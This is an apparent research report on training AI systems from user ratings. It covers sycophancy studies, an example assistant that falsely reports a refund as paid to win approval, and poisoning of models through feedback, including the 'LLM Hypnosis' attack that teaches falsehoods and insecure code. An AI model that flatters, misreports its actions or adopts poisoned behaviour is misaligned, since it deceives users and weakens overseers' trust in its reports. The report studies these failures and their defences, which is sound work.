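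The claim is much weaker when users can't see the failure. Suppose that a share q of the refund shop's customers give a thumbs-up when the assistant admits that a payment has failed. Everyone gives a thumbs-up to a false report of success, except for a share d who discover the truth before they rate. The false report then wins more approval whenever:

1 − d > q

If 30% of customers approve of an honest admission, lying wins more approval unless at least 70% discover the lie before they rate the chat. A refund can take days to reach a bank account, so almost no customers will have discovered the lie by then. The shop could penalise a discovered lie far more heavily than an admitted failure, but this would have no effect on undiscovered lies. It would do better to ask for the rating a week later, or to compare the assistant's messages with the payment records.

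Jackson and colleagues expect something similar to happen as coding agents take on longer jobs. Programmers will respond less often, but they will have a clearer basis for judgement because they will see a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with bugs that stop a program from running, but not with security flaws that programmers never notice.

### What earlier training had already taught

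This report has so far treated approval as the cause of sycophancy. Many researchers share this view and blame preference tuning in particular, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a more limited claim in its title, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) strengthens a tendency that already exists. Several recent studies have tested where the tendency begins by examining models at successive stages of training.

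Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through training on general text, then on example answers, then on preferences. In separate tests, they measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, whether it agrees with the user's opinions, and whether it spares the user's feelings in personal advice. The table averages the results over the three models, and higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

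| Test | General text only | After example answers | After preference tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Spares the user's feelings | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference tuning began. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest later increases came from a stage that rewarded one model for verifiably correct results rather than approval. But Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the tuning data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so the preferences did favor sycophancy, as the common view predicts. They also point out that many of the example answers came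 from larger commercial models that had already been through preference tuning. Some of the apparent effect of the examples may therefore come from that earlier tuning.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 model versions from five lines of development in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In one test, the question included a wrong claim, such as "I think the answer is B". Even models trained only on general text shifted towards the claim, and they shifted more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. In another test, the model answered first and the user then objected without giving a reason. The models trained only on general text mostly kept their correct answers, but every version with further training gave way more often than the model it came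 from. This increase was already present after training on example answers. Preference tuning then made one line of models give way less often and another more often.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about objections. They examined 741 versions of models from 30 lines of development and found that most already gave way to users before any training on example answers or preferences. Later training changed how often they abandoned an answer by a median of 11 percentage points, upwards in some lines and downwards in others. The two studies may disagree because Yao and colleagues looked at correct answers that the model had chosen itself, while Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer for it, mostly on moral questions.

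Such differences are common in this field. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and warned that results from different methods are hard to compare. None of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic.

These studies give good reason to doubt that a developer could prevent sycophancy just by refusing to train on users' ratings. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer adds ratings to the training of a system already in use, because the three models that Yang and colleagues followed learned from prepared datasets, not from their own users' ratings. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, training for approval made a safety-trained model much worse within a few rounds, so the effect can be larger than the small average seen in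 ordinary preference tuning.

A simple calculation shows how earlier training and ratings can both matter. Reinforcement learning for chatbots usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Let Δ be the extra reward that a flattering answer earns over a frank one, and let c be the strength of the penalty. The model with the best balance of reward and penalty then has:

odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(Δ/c)

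Suppose earlier training leaves a model flattering 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the ratings favor flattery enough that Δ is about 1.4 times c. Retraining then multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. If the developer retrains each new model with the same advantage for flattery, the odds quadruple each time, and the share rises to 64% after the second round and 88% after the third. A model that never flattered would stay at zero, because its odds of flattering are zero and multiplying them has no effect.

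This suggests limiting the multiplier, since no developer can count on a starting point of zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes training that prevents any increase in agreement with the user's position. Of the models that meet this condition, the method selects the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so the developer could keep much of what the model learned from people's preferences. But limiting agreement wouldn't stop a model from falsely reporting that a booking succeeded, because that doesn't involve agreeing with the user's opinion.

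After each update, a developer also needs to check which questions the model gives way on, as well as its average sycophancy. Huang and Cai found that later training largely determined which questions these were. For one model, Tülu-3 8B, they first predicted the questions from its answers without pressure. Adding results from the version produced by its own preference-tuning stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from a model trained differently from the same starting point removed only 19%. Retraining on customers' ratings could therefore make the refund assistant give way less on damaged goods and start giving way on missing parcels, with no change in its overall score.

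## When participants corrupt the training data

The customers whose ratings trained the refund assistant to flatter or mislead them did not intend that result. Suppose instead that a group of fraudsters opens thirty accounts at the shop. They claim refunds for parcels that did arrive, rate every refusal badly and every payment well, and keep this up for a month so that the next version of the assistant will pay such claims. This is data poisoning, which means feeding a training process data meant to corrupt the result.

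A single customer who lies about a parcel to get a refund, then gives the refusal one star, is a borderline attacker. He probably isn't thinking about the next update, but his rating affects the weights in the same way an attacker's would. So do ratings given out of politeness or by mistake, which look like any other rating in the training data. Unlike these users, attackers choose which cases to rate and can change their tactics when the developer responds.

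Many accounts of poisoning assume the attacker has more access than this. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes adversaries who alter a dataset or its labels by compromising a supplier or after getting into the system. A developer can guard against these attacks by vetting suppliers and controlling who can reach the data. Those measures don't stop poisoning through feedback, because the developer has invited everyone to send feedback.

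### Spam filters

This problem appeared early in spam filters because they retrain on their users' mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can only send email, and all of it enters the training data labelled as spam. Those labels are correct, so the attack works even if the staff never mislabel a message.

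SpamBayes gives each word a score based on where it has appeared before. Leaving out an adjustment for rare words, the score is:

share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose an inbox has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "quarterly" appears in one spam message and 50 legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.02, a strong sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 messages packed with ordinary words, including "quarterly". The word now appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.67. The attacker's messages make up only 1% of the mail, but they are two-thirds of the messages that contain "quarterly". The scores of thousands of other words rise at the same time, and the filter starts to treat normal business mail as spam.

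The researchers' most effective practical attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. They judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. They acknowledge that the 1% figure understates the attack's size, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the training messages, the attack messages contained over six times as many words as all the original mail.

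A more selective attack needs far less text. A dishonest contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification 60% of the time. The victim would have little reason to suspect anything from the rest of the mail.

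These attackers only sent mail, but others have used the feedback button itself. Bursztein (2018), who helped defend Gmail, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammers made at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to shift Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He doesn't say how far any of them succeeded, but they show that people will organise false feedback against a deployed system when they can profit from the result.

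Attackers also use feedback to get legitimate content punished. Bursztein describes a group from the message board 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. He also describes a black-market post that discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He advises designers to assume that somebody will use any feedback mechanism against innocent people. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback arranged it, since some attackers boost other people's content to cover their tracks.

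### What Tay learned

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Tay is a famous example of users corrupting an AI system, but the evidence that they did so by training it is weaker than is commonly assumed.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that many of the worst of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets were copies of users' words. Anyone could tell Tay to repeat a phrase, and it would. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay seemed designed to repeat users' statements to engage them, apparently without automatic filters for racist labels and common swear words. Copying a phrase on command doesn't require changing a model's weights, so those tweets are not evidence of poisoning.

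Other offensive tweets came without such a command. During an ordinary conversation, someone asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and it replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Reason concluded that Tay was drawing on users' racist remarks when it answered other people, and pointed to a developer's claim that it improved the more people talked to it. But Tay had also been built from public data before its release, and the Gervais reply could have come from that data. Tay also called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism within the same 15 hours, which doesn't look like the result of steady training in one direction.

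Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had "learned" from hateful users. Microsoft didn't clarify this. In its apology, preserved in the AI Incident Database, it blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld noted that the company didn't explain how the attack worked, though many people believed that Tay added phrases to its vocabulary when users asked it to repeat them.

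The two explanations call for different repairs. If Tay was only repeating what users said, Microsoft could have removed the command. If it was learning from them, the company would also have needed to find what it had wrongly learned or return to an earlier version. Comparing Tay's answers to the same questions before and after that day would help show which explanation was right, but only Microsoft could have done this.

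### One user with a rating button

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked how much one ordinary user could change a language model by rating its answers. Their attacker chooses what to ask and whether to give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model writes all the answers, so the attacker can only get a false statement into the training data by first getting the model to produce it.

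The attack works because a model can answer the same request in different ways. The attacker sets up a situation in which the model sometimes gives the false answer and sometimes the true one, then approves only the false one. He needs this mix because he can't approve an answer the model never gives, and his approval changes little if the model always gives it. After training, the model can favor the false answer even when other people ask it ordinary questions.

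The researchers mostly used Zephyr-7B-beta and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, two open models with about 7 billion weights each. In the standard experiment, they trained the model with KTO on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 200 (10%) of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data.

The researchers first measured how much damage such training could do in the hands of an attacker with inside access who could write the false answers himself. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model false facts as well as a tone of voice. These figures are an upper bound, however, and don't describe what an ordinary user achieved.

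The next table covers an attacker who could only prompt the model and rate its responses. The attacker's goals were to make the model treat an invented animal as real, to spread false financial news, and to make the model write code that skips a standard security check.

| Attacker's goal | Chose the attacker's answer in multiple choice | Gave the attacker's answer to open questions |
|---|---|---|
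| Invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect in the standard experiment |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No clear effect in the standard experiment |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so a model that picked at random would score 50%. At 51%, the model had gone from usually choosing the true answer about the invented animal to choosing the false one about half the time. The higher figure, 65%, came from a version in which the attacker's requests included the question the researchers later asked.

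The attack on facts mostly failed when the model was asked open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The model went back to its original answers even when the researchers raised the number of poisoned examples to 2,000 out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but one person is unlikely to supply half of a provider's ratings.

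The attack on code worked much better. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new claim that contradicts its knowledge. Insecure code is also common enough to look normal, and it still runs. A programmer who accepts it may never notice the flaw, so other users' ratings are unlikely to counteract the attack.

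The researchers repeated the attack on the invented animal with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. They describe the effect as comparable, but the figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. This supports their claim that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, but also suggests that the choice of method affects how much damage an attacker can do.

The researchers ran these experiments in a laboratory pipeline that imitated a provider's, with a simulated record of the attacker's ratings. They also tested whether GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI, would produce the attacker's statements when set up in the same way, and it did 43% of the time. They did not retrain GPT-5 or send poisoned ratings through any company's product, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

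### Whether a crowd dilutes the attack

Even a provider with millions of users can't assume that 200 malicious ratings will have little effect, because few other ratings may concern the same kind of request. Suppose the refund assistant's developer collects 10,000 ratings in a month from all the shops it supplies, and the fraudsters contribute 60. That is 0.6% of the total. But if only 100 of the ratings, including those 60, concern a disputed second parcel, the fraudsters have supplied 60% of the ratings the model will learn from on such claims. Ratings of how it handled other requests, such as a refund for a broken kettle, don't contradict the fraudsters' ratings.

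SpamBayes failed for the same reason, since any given word was missing from most honest mail. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the model likewise learned harmful behaviour from only 2% of its users.

In the false-news experiment, Hillel and colleagues tested whether adding clean examples would dilute the effect of the poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoned examples. They concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while most of the clean ones are about something else. They also cite a 2025 paper by Alexandra Souly and others, *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, which reached a similar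 conclusion about training data more generally.

This is good evidence against relying on dilution alone, but it doesn't establish that an attack using a fixed number of ratings would work at any scale. The 73% comes from two-option questions, on which the attack looked strongest, and ten thousand clean examples is far fewer than a large provider has. For open questions, the only run that had any effect on false facts increased both the number of poisoned examples and their share, so it can't show which mattered.

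The clean examples in the experiment also didn't come from people checking the false headlines. On a real service, many people might ask about the stock market on the same day, and some of them would give a false answer a thumbs-down. A crowd therefore probably offers real protection on popular subjects, but much less on a small company's reputation, a rarely used piece of software or one shop's split orders, which may get only a few dozen ratings.

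### Defences and what they cost honest participants

Bursztein recommends making sure that no small group of users can supply a large part of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples it takes from each account, or give each further example from the same account less weight. Suppose every rating counts for 90% as much as the one before. However many ratings an account sends, their combined weight can't exceed:

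1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

An attacker who submits 200 ratings from one account then has only the influence of ten ratings, and would need about 20 accounts to regain the influence of all 200. An honest clerk who makes 200 careful corrections loses just as much influence. This may be a small loss for a chatbot with many users, since Jin and colleagues got a better model from many occasional contributors than from ten heavy ones. It is a greater loss for a robot whose one experienced supervisor knows most of what it needs to learn.

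Caps also encourage attackers to spread their ratings across many accounts. Bursztein says the widespread use of limits on accounts and internet addresses has helped create a busy black market in both. The thirty accounts in the refund example need only two ratings each to reach 60, so a cap would hardly affect them.

Reputation weights address some of this by giving more influence to accounts whose past feedback proved reliable. New accounts then have little influence, which makes bought accounts less useful but also discounts honest newcomers. A patient attacker can still build up a reputation before using it. If the developer measures reliability by agreement with other users, it will discount the few customers who correctly report missing second parcels. Checking past claims against warehouse records would avoid this but take much more work.

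Outlier checks examine the feedback itself. Nelson and colleagues tried one that trains small filters with and without each new message, then compares how accurately they classify other messages. It rejects the new message if including it lowers accuracy too much. In a preliminary trial, the check caught every message from the broad attack without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the selective attack, because that attack affects only how the filter classifies a future message that isn't in the test. They also tried adjusting the filter's cut-off scores after an attack. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all the real spam "unsure".

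This kind of check can also reject the corrections a system needs most. A truthful complaint about a second parcel looks like a harmful example when it is checked against the refund assistant's cases from before the shop split its orders. After such a change, honest reports of it and coordinated lies may both appear as a sudden group of ratings that contradict earlier ones, so someone has to investigate which they are. Retraining a large language model to test each rating separately would also take far too much computation, so a developer would have to test ratings in batches or use a warning sign that takes less computation to check.

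Waiting before training gives people time for that investigation. It also makes it harder for attackers to learn which tactics work, which is why Bursztein advises giving people who probe a system as little information as possible, as late as possible. But delay fits poorly with the method behind Cursor's Tab model, which needs reactions to the current version within hours. And while the refund shop waits, customers with missing parcels continue to be wrongly refused refunds.

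Bursztein also recommends testing a new version before launch on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content, and running it beside the old version on the same traffic to see what has changed. But the models in *LLM Hypnosis* kept their scores on general tests while their answers on the poisoned subjects changed, so an overall score would not have revealed the attack. Comparing the two versions on real traffic can reveal changes that nobody predicted. Staff then have to decide which changes are improvements, and this review also delays honest users' corrections.

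Bursztein wrote in 2018 about systems that sort content into good and bad, such as spam filters. A chatbot's answers are open-ended, which gives an attacker many more places to hide a change.

The most thorough way to protect other people is to let each user's feedback train only their own copy of the model. A user who teaches a personal assistant that an invented animal exists then misleads nobody else. The drawback is that honest users can't help each other either, so each has to teach the same lessons again. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that this loss may be modest for personal preferences, but it could be large for facts about the world. If a programmer discovered that a suggested function was insecure and corrected his copy, other users' copies could still suggest it.

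A separate copy also protects its owner only if nobody else can supply its training data. Nelson and colleagues expected their attacks to work about as well on a personal spam filter as on a shared one, because strangers can send mail to either. If the refund shop had its own copy of the assistant, the fraudsters' ratings could no longer affect other shops, but their 60 ratings would make up a larger share of a smaller pool of training data. The shop would do better to use ratings to select claims for its staff to examine, and to train only on claims the staff have checked against the delivery records.

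## What taking part does to trust

If the refund shop has its staff check claims against the delivery records, the assistant gets better training data, but the staff spend much of their week looking at its mistakes. They might trust it less than it deserves, or trust it more because they have helped to improve it. Researchers have found both effects, partly because they use "trust" to mean different things.

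### Four meanings of trust

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, for example by agreeing or disagreeing that a system "performs reliably". Perceived accuracy is their estimate of how often the system is right. Willingness to use is whether they rely on it when they could do the task themselves. A clerk may think an assistant is right 80% of the time and still decline to use it because she expects to be right 90% of the time.

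Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. To measure it, a researcher has to know the system's reliability as well as the person's opinion. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts one from the other:

gap = person's trust − system's trustworthiness

A large positive gap means that the person trusts the system too much, and a large negative gap means that they trust it too little. The system's trustworthiness is hard to estimate. Ding and colleagues started every session with an estimate of 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general benchmark, although participants were using the chatbot for hiring, finance and law. As a result, the chatbot classed every participant as too distrustful before they had read any answers. The refund shop would make a similar mistake if it judged its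 staff's trust against the developer's test scores, which don't cover split orders.

### Being heard and being ignored

Research on human decision-making suggests that taking part should raise trust. In 1995 Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza found that team members put more trust in a leader who considered their input, and were more confident that the team had decided correctly. A year later, Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke found that people considered a decision procedure fairer and trusted it more when they could contribute to it. In both studies, people who saw their views ignored trusted the process less.

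In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) expected people to trust an AI system more if it improved after they gave feedback, and less if it didn't.

However, a chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-down usually learns nothing about what happened to that feedback, whereas a team leader can tell people how their suggestions affected the decision, and the volunteers who voted on the food charity's algorithm could see how each group had ranked the options. Honeycutt and colleagues' later paper cites earlier work in which users who saw no meaningful change after giving feedback became more frustrated than if the system had never offered them the option.

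### Correcting a face detector

For the 2020 experiment, the researchers recruited 153 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30, believing that an AI system had drawn a box around each human face. In fact, the researchers had prepared the boxes by hand and put mistakes in 18 of the photographs by boxing things that weren't faces or leaving faces without a box.

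One group corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds for a supposed update. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. In each group, some people saw the system's accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and the rest saw it stay at 80%.

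People who corrected the mistakes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Both effects were modest. Correcting accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers about trust (effect size 0.049) and 3.5% of the variation in their answers about accuracy (0.035).

Whether accuracy rose or fell made no significant difference to trust, even though participants who saw the system improve did notice. One reason may be that everyone had seen 18 mistakes by the end, so the improving system had started out worse. Someone deciding whether it "performs reliably" could reasonably count all 18. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would feel about a system that made fewer mistakes overall because of their help.

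Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting mistakes makes them easier to remember, since fixing a wrong result took effort while confirming a correct one took little time. People may also have resented the extra work. But the two groups also differed in what they believed, because only the group that made corrections thought the system was learning.

### Three further experiments

In July 2026 Honeycutt and colleagues published an experiment that separated the two, along with two experiments on a different task. The first used the face detector again, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Some of its 107 participants corrected the boxes and the others marked results as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told only some people that the system would update. Two of the four combinations reused data from 2020, so the experiment extended the earlier one rather than independently replicating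 it.

Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference to their trust in it or to how accurate they thought it was. But this was a weak test, because the people who were told this only mildly believed it. Their average agreement that the system used their feedback correctly was 4.71 out of 7, where 4 is neutral.

The detailed results of this experiment show no significant difference in trust, and the researchers also report the difference in perceived accuracy as not significant (p = 0.050). They therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that correcting objective errors lowered both. The only significant effect of correcting was that people who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse (effect size 0.037), although its accuracy never changed. An experiment with 107 people could easily have missed effects as small as those found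 in 2020, so it doesn't refute them, but the evidence that correcting lowers stated trust still comes mainly from the earlier experiment.

In the other two experiments, participants read 45 extracts from history and computer science textbooks. A program guessed each extract's subject and listed the five words that had influenced its guess most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected wrong guesses, and some also chose better words. People can disagree about which words matter most, so the researchers considered this feedback more subjective.

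| Experiment | Participants | Task | Effect of feedback on stated trust | Effect of feedback on perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Faces | Lower (0.049) | Lower (0.035) |
| 2026, first | 107 | Faces | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.050) |
| 2026, second | 144 | Textbook extracts | Not significant | Not significant |
| 2026, third | 94 | Textbook extracts | Not significant | Not significant |

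People who worked on the textbook extracts also came to think the program was improving, whether or not they gave feedback, although it was right 80% of the time in every round.

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that the kind of feedback matters. When people correct an obvious mistake, they focus on the system's failure, but when they choose better words, they may feel they are teaching it to think as they do. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they never varied how subjective the feedback was within one task. Unlike the face detector, the textbook program also explained its guesses.

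Another result counts against their explanation. One group in the textbook experiments corrected the program's guesses, which were objectively right or wrong, and trusted it about as much as people who gave no feedback. Effort may explain the results better, since redrawing boxes on a photograph takes longer than choosing between two subjects. In all four experiments, people in the feedback groups had to respond to every item. Most real users give feedback only when they want to, and nobody has tested whether making feedback optional changes the effect.

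### When people can adjust the answer

Research on people's reluctance to use algorithms is more encouraging about giving them some control. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They often avoid the algorithm even after watching it outperform the person.

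*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, looked for a remedy. In three studies, participants had a financial incentive to forecast well and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could change its forecasts, even if only slightly, and they performed better as a result.

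A replication with 180 participants, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), found the same pattern. When participants could adjust the model's predictions within a limit, 73.9% chose to rely on it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Showing participants how the model worked made no significant difference (about 64% chose it, compared with 60% of those who weren't shown).

But adjusting a forecast doesn't retrain the algorithm. It is like letting staff in the refund shop overrule a refusal. So the studies suggest that the shop could, without retraining the assistant, make staff more willing to use it.

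Retraining might still add to trust. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research suggesting that people rely less on an algorithm after an error partly because they doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. Staff would have a reason to drop that doubt if they saw their corrections take effect, instead of having to overrule the same mistake every day.

### Feedback with and without explanations

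*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested feedback and explanations together in two experiments with 180 participants each. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's email, and reviewed 20 messages that a program had labelled as about hockey or baseball. On a separate test set, the program was right 76.5% of the time in the first experiment and 94.4% in the second. Participants either gave no feedback, corrected or confirmed the labels, or told the program which words to look for. Some also saw the three words that had most influenced each label.

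With the weaker program, both kinds of feedback raised participants' stated trust and reduced their frustration. But participants who gave feedback by choosing words for the program thought it was less accurate than those who gave no feedback did. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, mainly because they showed how poor the program's reasons were.

The wording of the questions may explain this. The researchers had told participants that the program would learn from their feedback after the 20 messages. The trust question was whether they would trust it to sort their boss's email, while the accuracy question was whether it was able to tell the two sports apart. Participants may have based their trust on the improved program they expected, and their estimate of its accuracy on the mistakes they had just seen. In the face experiments, by contrast, the main trust question was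 about how the system performed, and participants had already worked through every round.

With the stronger program, feedback had no consistent effect on trust. However, participants who had to choose words without seeing the program's reasons trusted it less than participants who neither chose words nor saw its reasons. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed help when they can't see why the program needs it.

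After the experiments, the researchers applied the feedback to see how much it would have helped. The weaker program's accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with chosen words. The stronger program had less room to improve, and reached 95.1% and 95.8%. Participants often expected more than the facts justified. In the first experiment, 53% of the people who gave no feedback thought the program would now correctly label a message it had previously got wrong, though nothing had happened that could change it. If users assume that a system learns by itself, they may trust it because of improvements that nobody has made.

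### When feedback really trains the system

Unlike these experiments, *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership* (Dalangin, Gordon and Roy, 2024) let participants use a system that had really learned from them. About 350 people trained a program to play the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks together. After each move, they could press a key to give positive or negative feedback, and each press adjusted the program's weights. They had up to 20 minutes and could watch the program play before they submitted it.

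Afterwards, participants rated how trustworthy their program was from 1 to 5. The researchers compared this with each person's earlier rating of AI in general. For ordinary Tetris, trust rose by an average of 1.24 points among people who preferred their own program to a pre-trained one, and by 0.53 among those who preferred the pre-trained one. In a harder version of the game, the first group's trust rose by 0.70 points and the second group's fell by 0.41.

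These increases were unrelated to how well the program played. Dalangin and colleagues attribute them to "psychological ownership", the feeling that something is one's own. If they are right, taking part can raise trust without making it better calibrated. But the researchers had designed the program so that most people's training would produce similar results, so performance varied little and any link with trust would have been hard to detect. They also had no comparison group that used a program without training it, so the increases might simply reflect some people trusting a Tetris program more than AI in general.

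### How the results can all be true

People can think less of a system and still be readier to use it, because the power to correct it makes its mistakes less costly. Suppose a clerk believes that the assistant decides a share a of claims correctly, and that she would catch a share c of its mistakes without spoiling any correct decisions. If she can overrule it, she expects the two of them together to get this share right:

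a + c × (1 − a)

Say she thinks the assistant is right on 80% of claims and that she would be right on 85% by herself. She will prefer to work alone if she can't overrule it, but if she can, and expects to catch half its mistakes, she will expect 90% of the final decisions to be right and use it. A month of correcting mistakes might lower her estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 76%. She would still expect 88% of the final decisions to be right, so she would keep using it.

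This fits both the loss of perceived accuracy in the 2020 face experiment and the greater willingness to use adjustable algorithms. Participants who corrected boxes gained nothing from it, since they had no use for the finished photographs, while those who adjusted forecasts had a financial reason to want them right. The refund shop's staff fall between these two groups. Their corrections help the customer immediately, but any improvement in the assistant depends on the developer and may come months later or not at all.

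### Trust after a failure

The experiments so far used systems that made ordinary mistakes from the start. A system that has worked well and then fails someone may be harder to trust again, and taking part in the repair might help. *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing this. The 252 participants watched short videos of a simulated robot making mistakes as it served water or picked up a faulty gear. When they noticed a mistake, they alerted the robot in their own words, and it corrected itself.

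On a five-point scale, average trust rose from between 1.3 and 1.6 after the mistake to about 4.2 after the correction. The paper reports that this restored trust to 73% of its initial level, but it describes that level as "preset", and participants rated their trust only after the mistake and after the correction.

Everyone in the study gave warnings and saw the robot recover. No comparison group saw the robot recover without help, so it is unclear whether people trusted it because they had helped or just because it succeeded. All four corrected videos ended in success, but in the researchers' own tests, their method avoided failure only 67% of the time. The warnings also guided one action at a time, so participants did not see whether the robot would avoid the same mistake later.

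No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured users' trust after they helped fix a system that had failed them. Recent studies of other kinds of repair give some idea of what to expect. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot failed and then apologised. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to try again, but after two, only 63% were. The robot's expressions made people feel better about the interaction, but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable.

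Improvement seems to restore trust better than words do. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reviews research in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. When a system showed that it had improved, trust rose above its starting level. If this holds for the refund assistant, customers will care most about whether it handles their next split order correctly, and may not mind who taught it to do so.

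Asking for help can also reduce trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had used a simpler way to repair trust. A message such as "your feedback will help us improve" is also a promise. If the shop shows it to customers after a wrongful refusal, and the assistant wrongly refuses their next split order too, they may trust the assistant less than if it had only apologised.

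Even a successful repair can lower trust if it reveals a problem that people had missed. Ding and colleagues secretly made the chatbot give flawed answers and sometimes correct them. Participants' measured trust did not change after 16 of 25 flaws. Across nine corrections, it rose after five and fell after three. With only 15 participants, the study can't show how common this is, and the participants did not make the corrections themselves. But it suggests that customers who never noticed a wrong refusal might trust the shop less once it tells them about the repair.

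To test the effect of participation directly, researchers would show everyone the same failure and the same repair, but ask only half the participants to supply corrections. Some systems would have to stay broken, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether helping made people's trust more accurate or simply higher.

### Whether lower trust is a harm

The 2020 face experiment gives the clearest reason to consider the loss of trust a harm. Everyone saw 18 mistakes, so people who corrected them had no better evidence that the system was unreliable than people who didn't. Honeycutt and colleagues treat the first group's lower opinion of the system as a bias. They cite a case in which train operators disabled automated alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased significantly.

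The opposing view is that many people trust AI systems too much to begin with. If a system is right 80% of the time, someone who lowers their estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 82% gets closer to the truth, but the same eight-point drop would make a correct estimate wrong. These studies provide some evidence of excessive trust, since people thought the textbook program was improving when it wasn't, and participants often didn't react when the chatbot's answers got worse. Correcting mistakes might make such people more careful.

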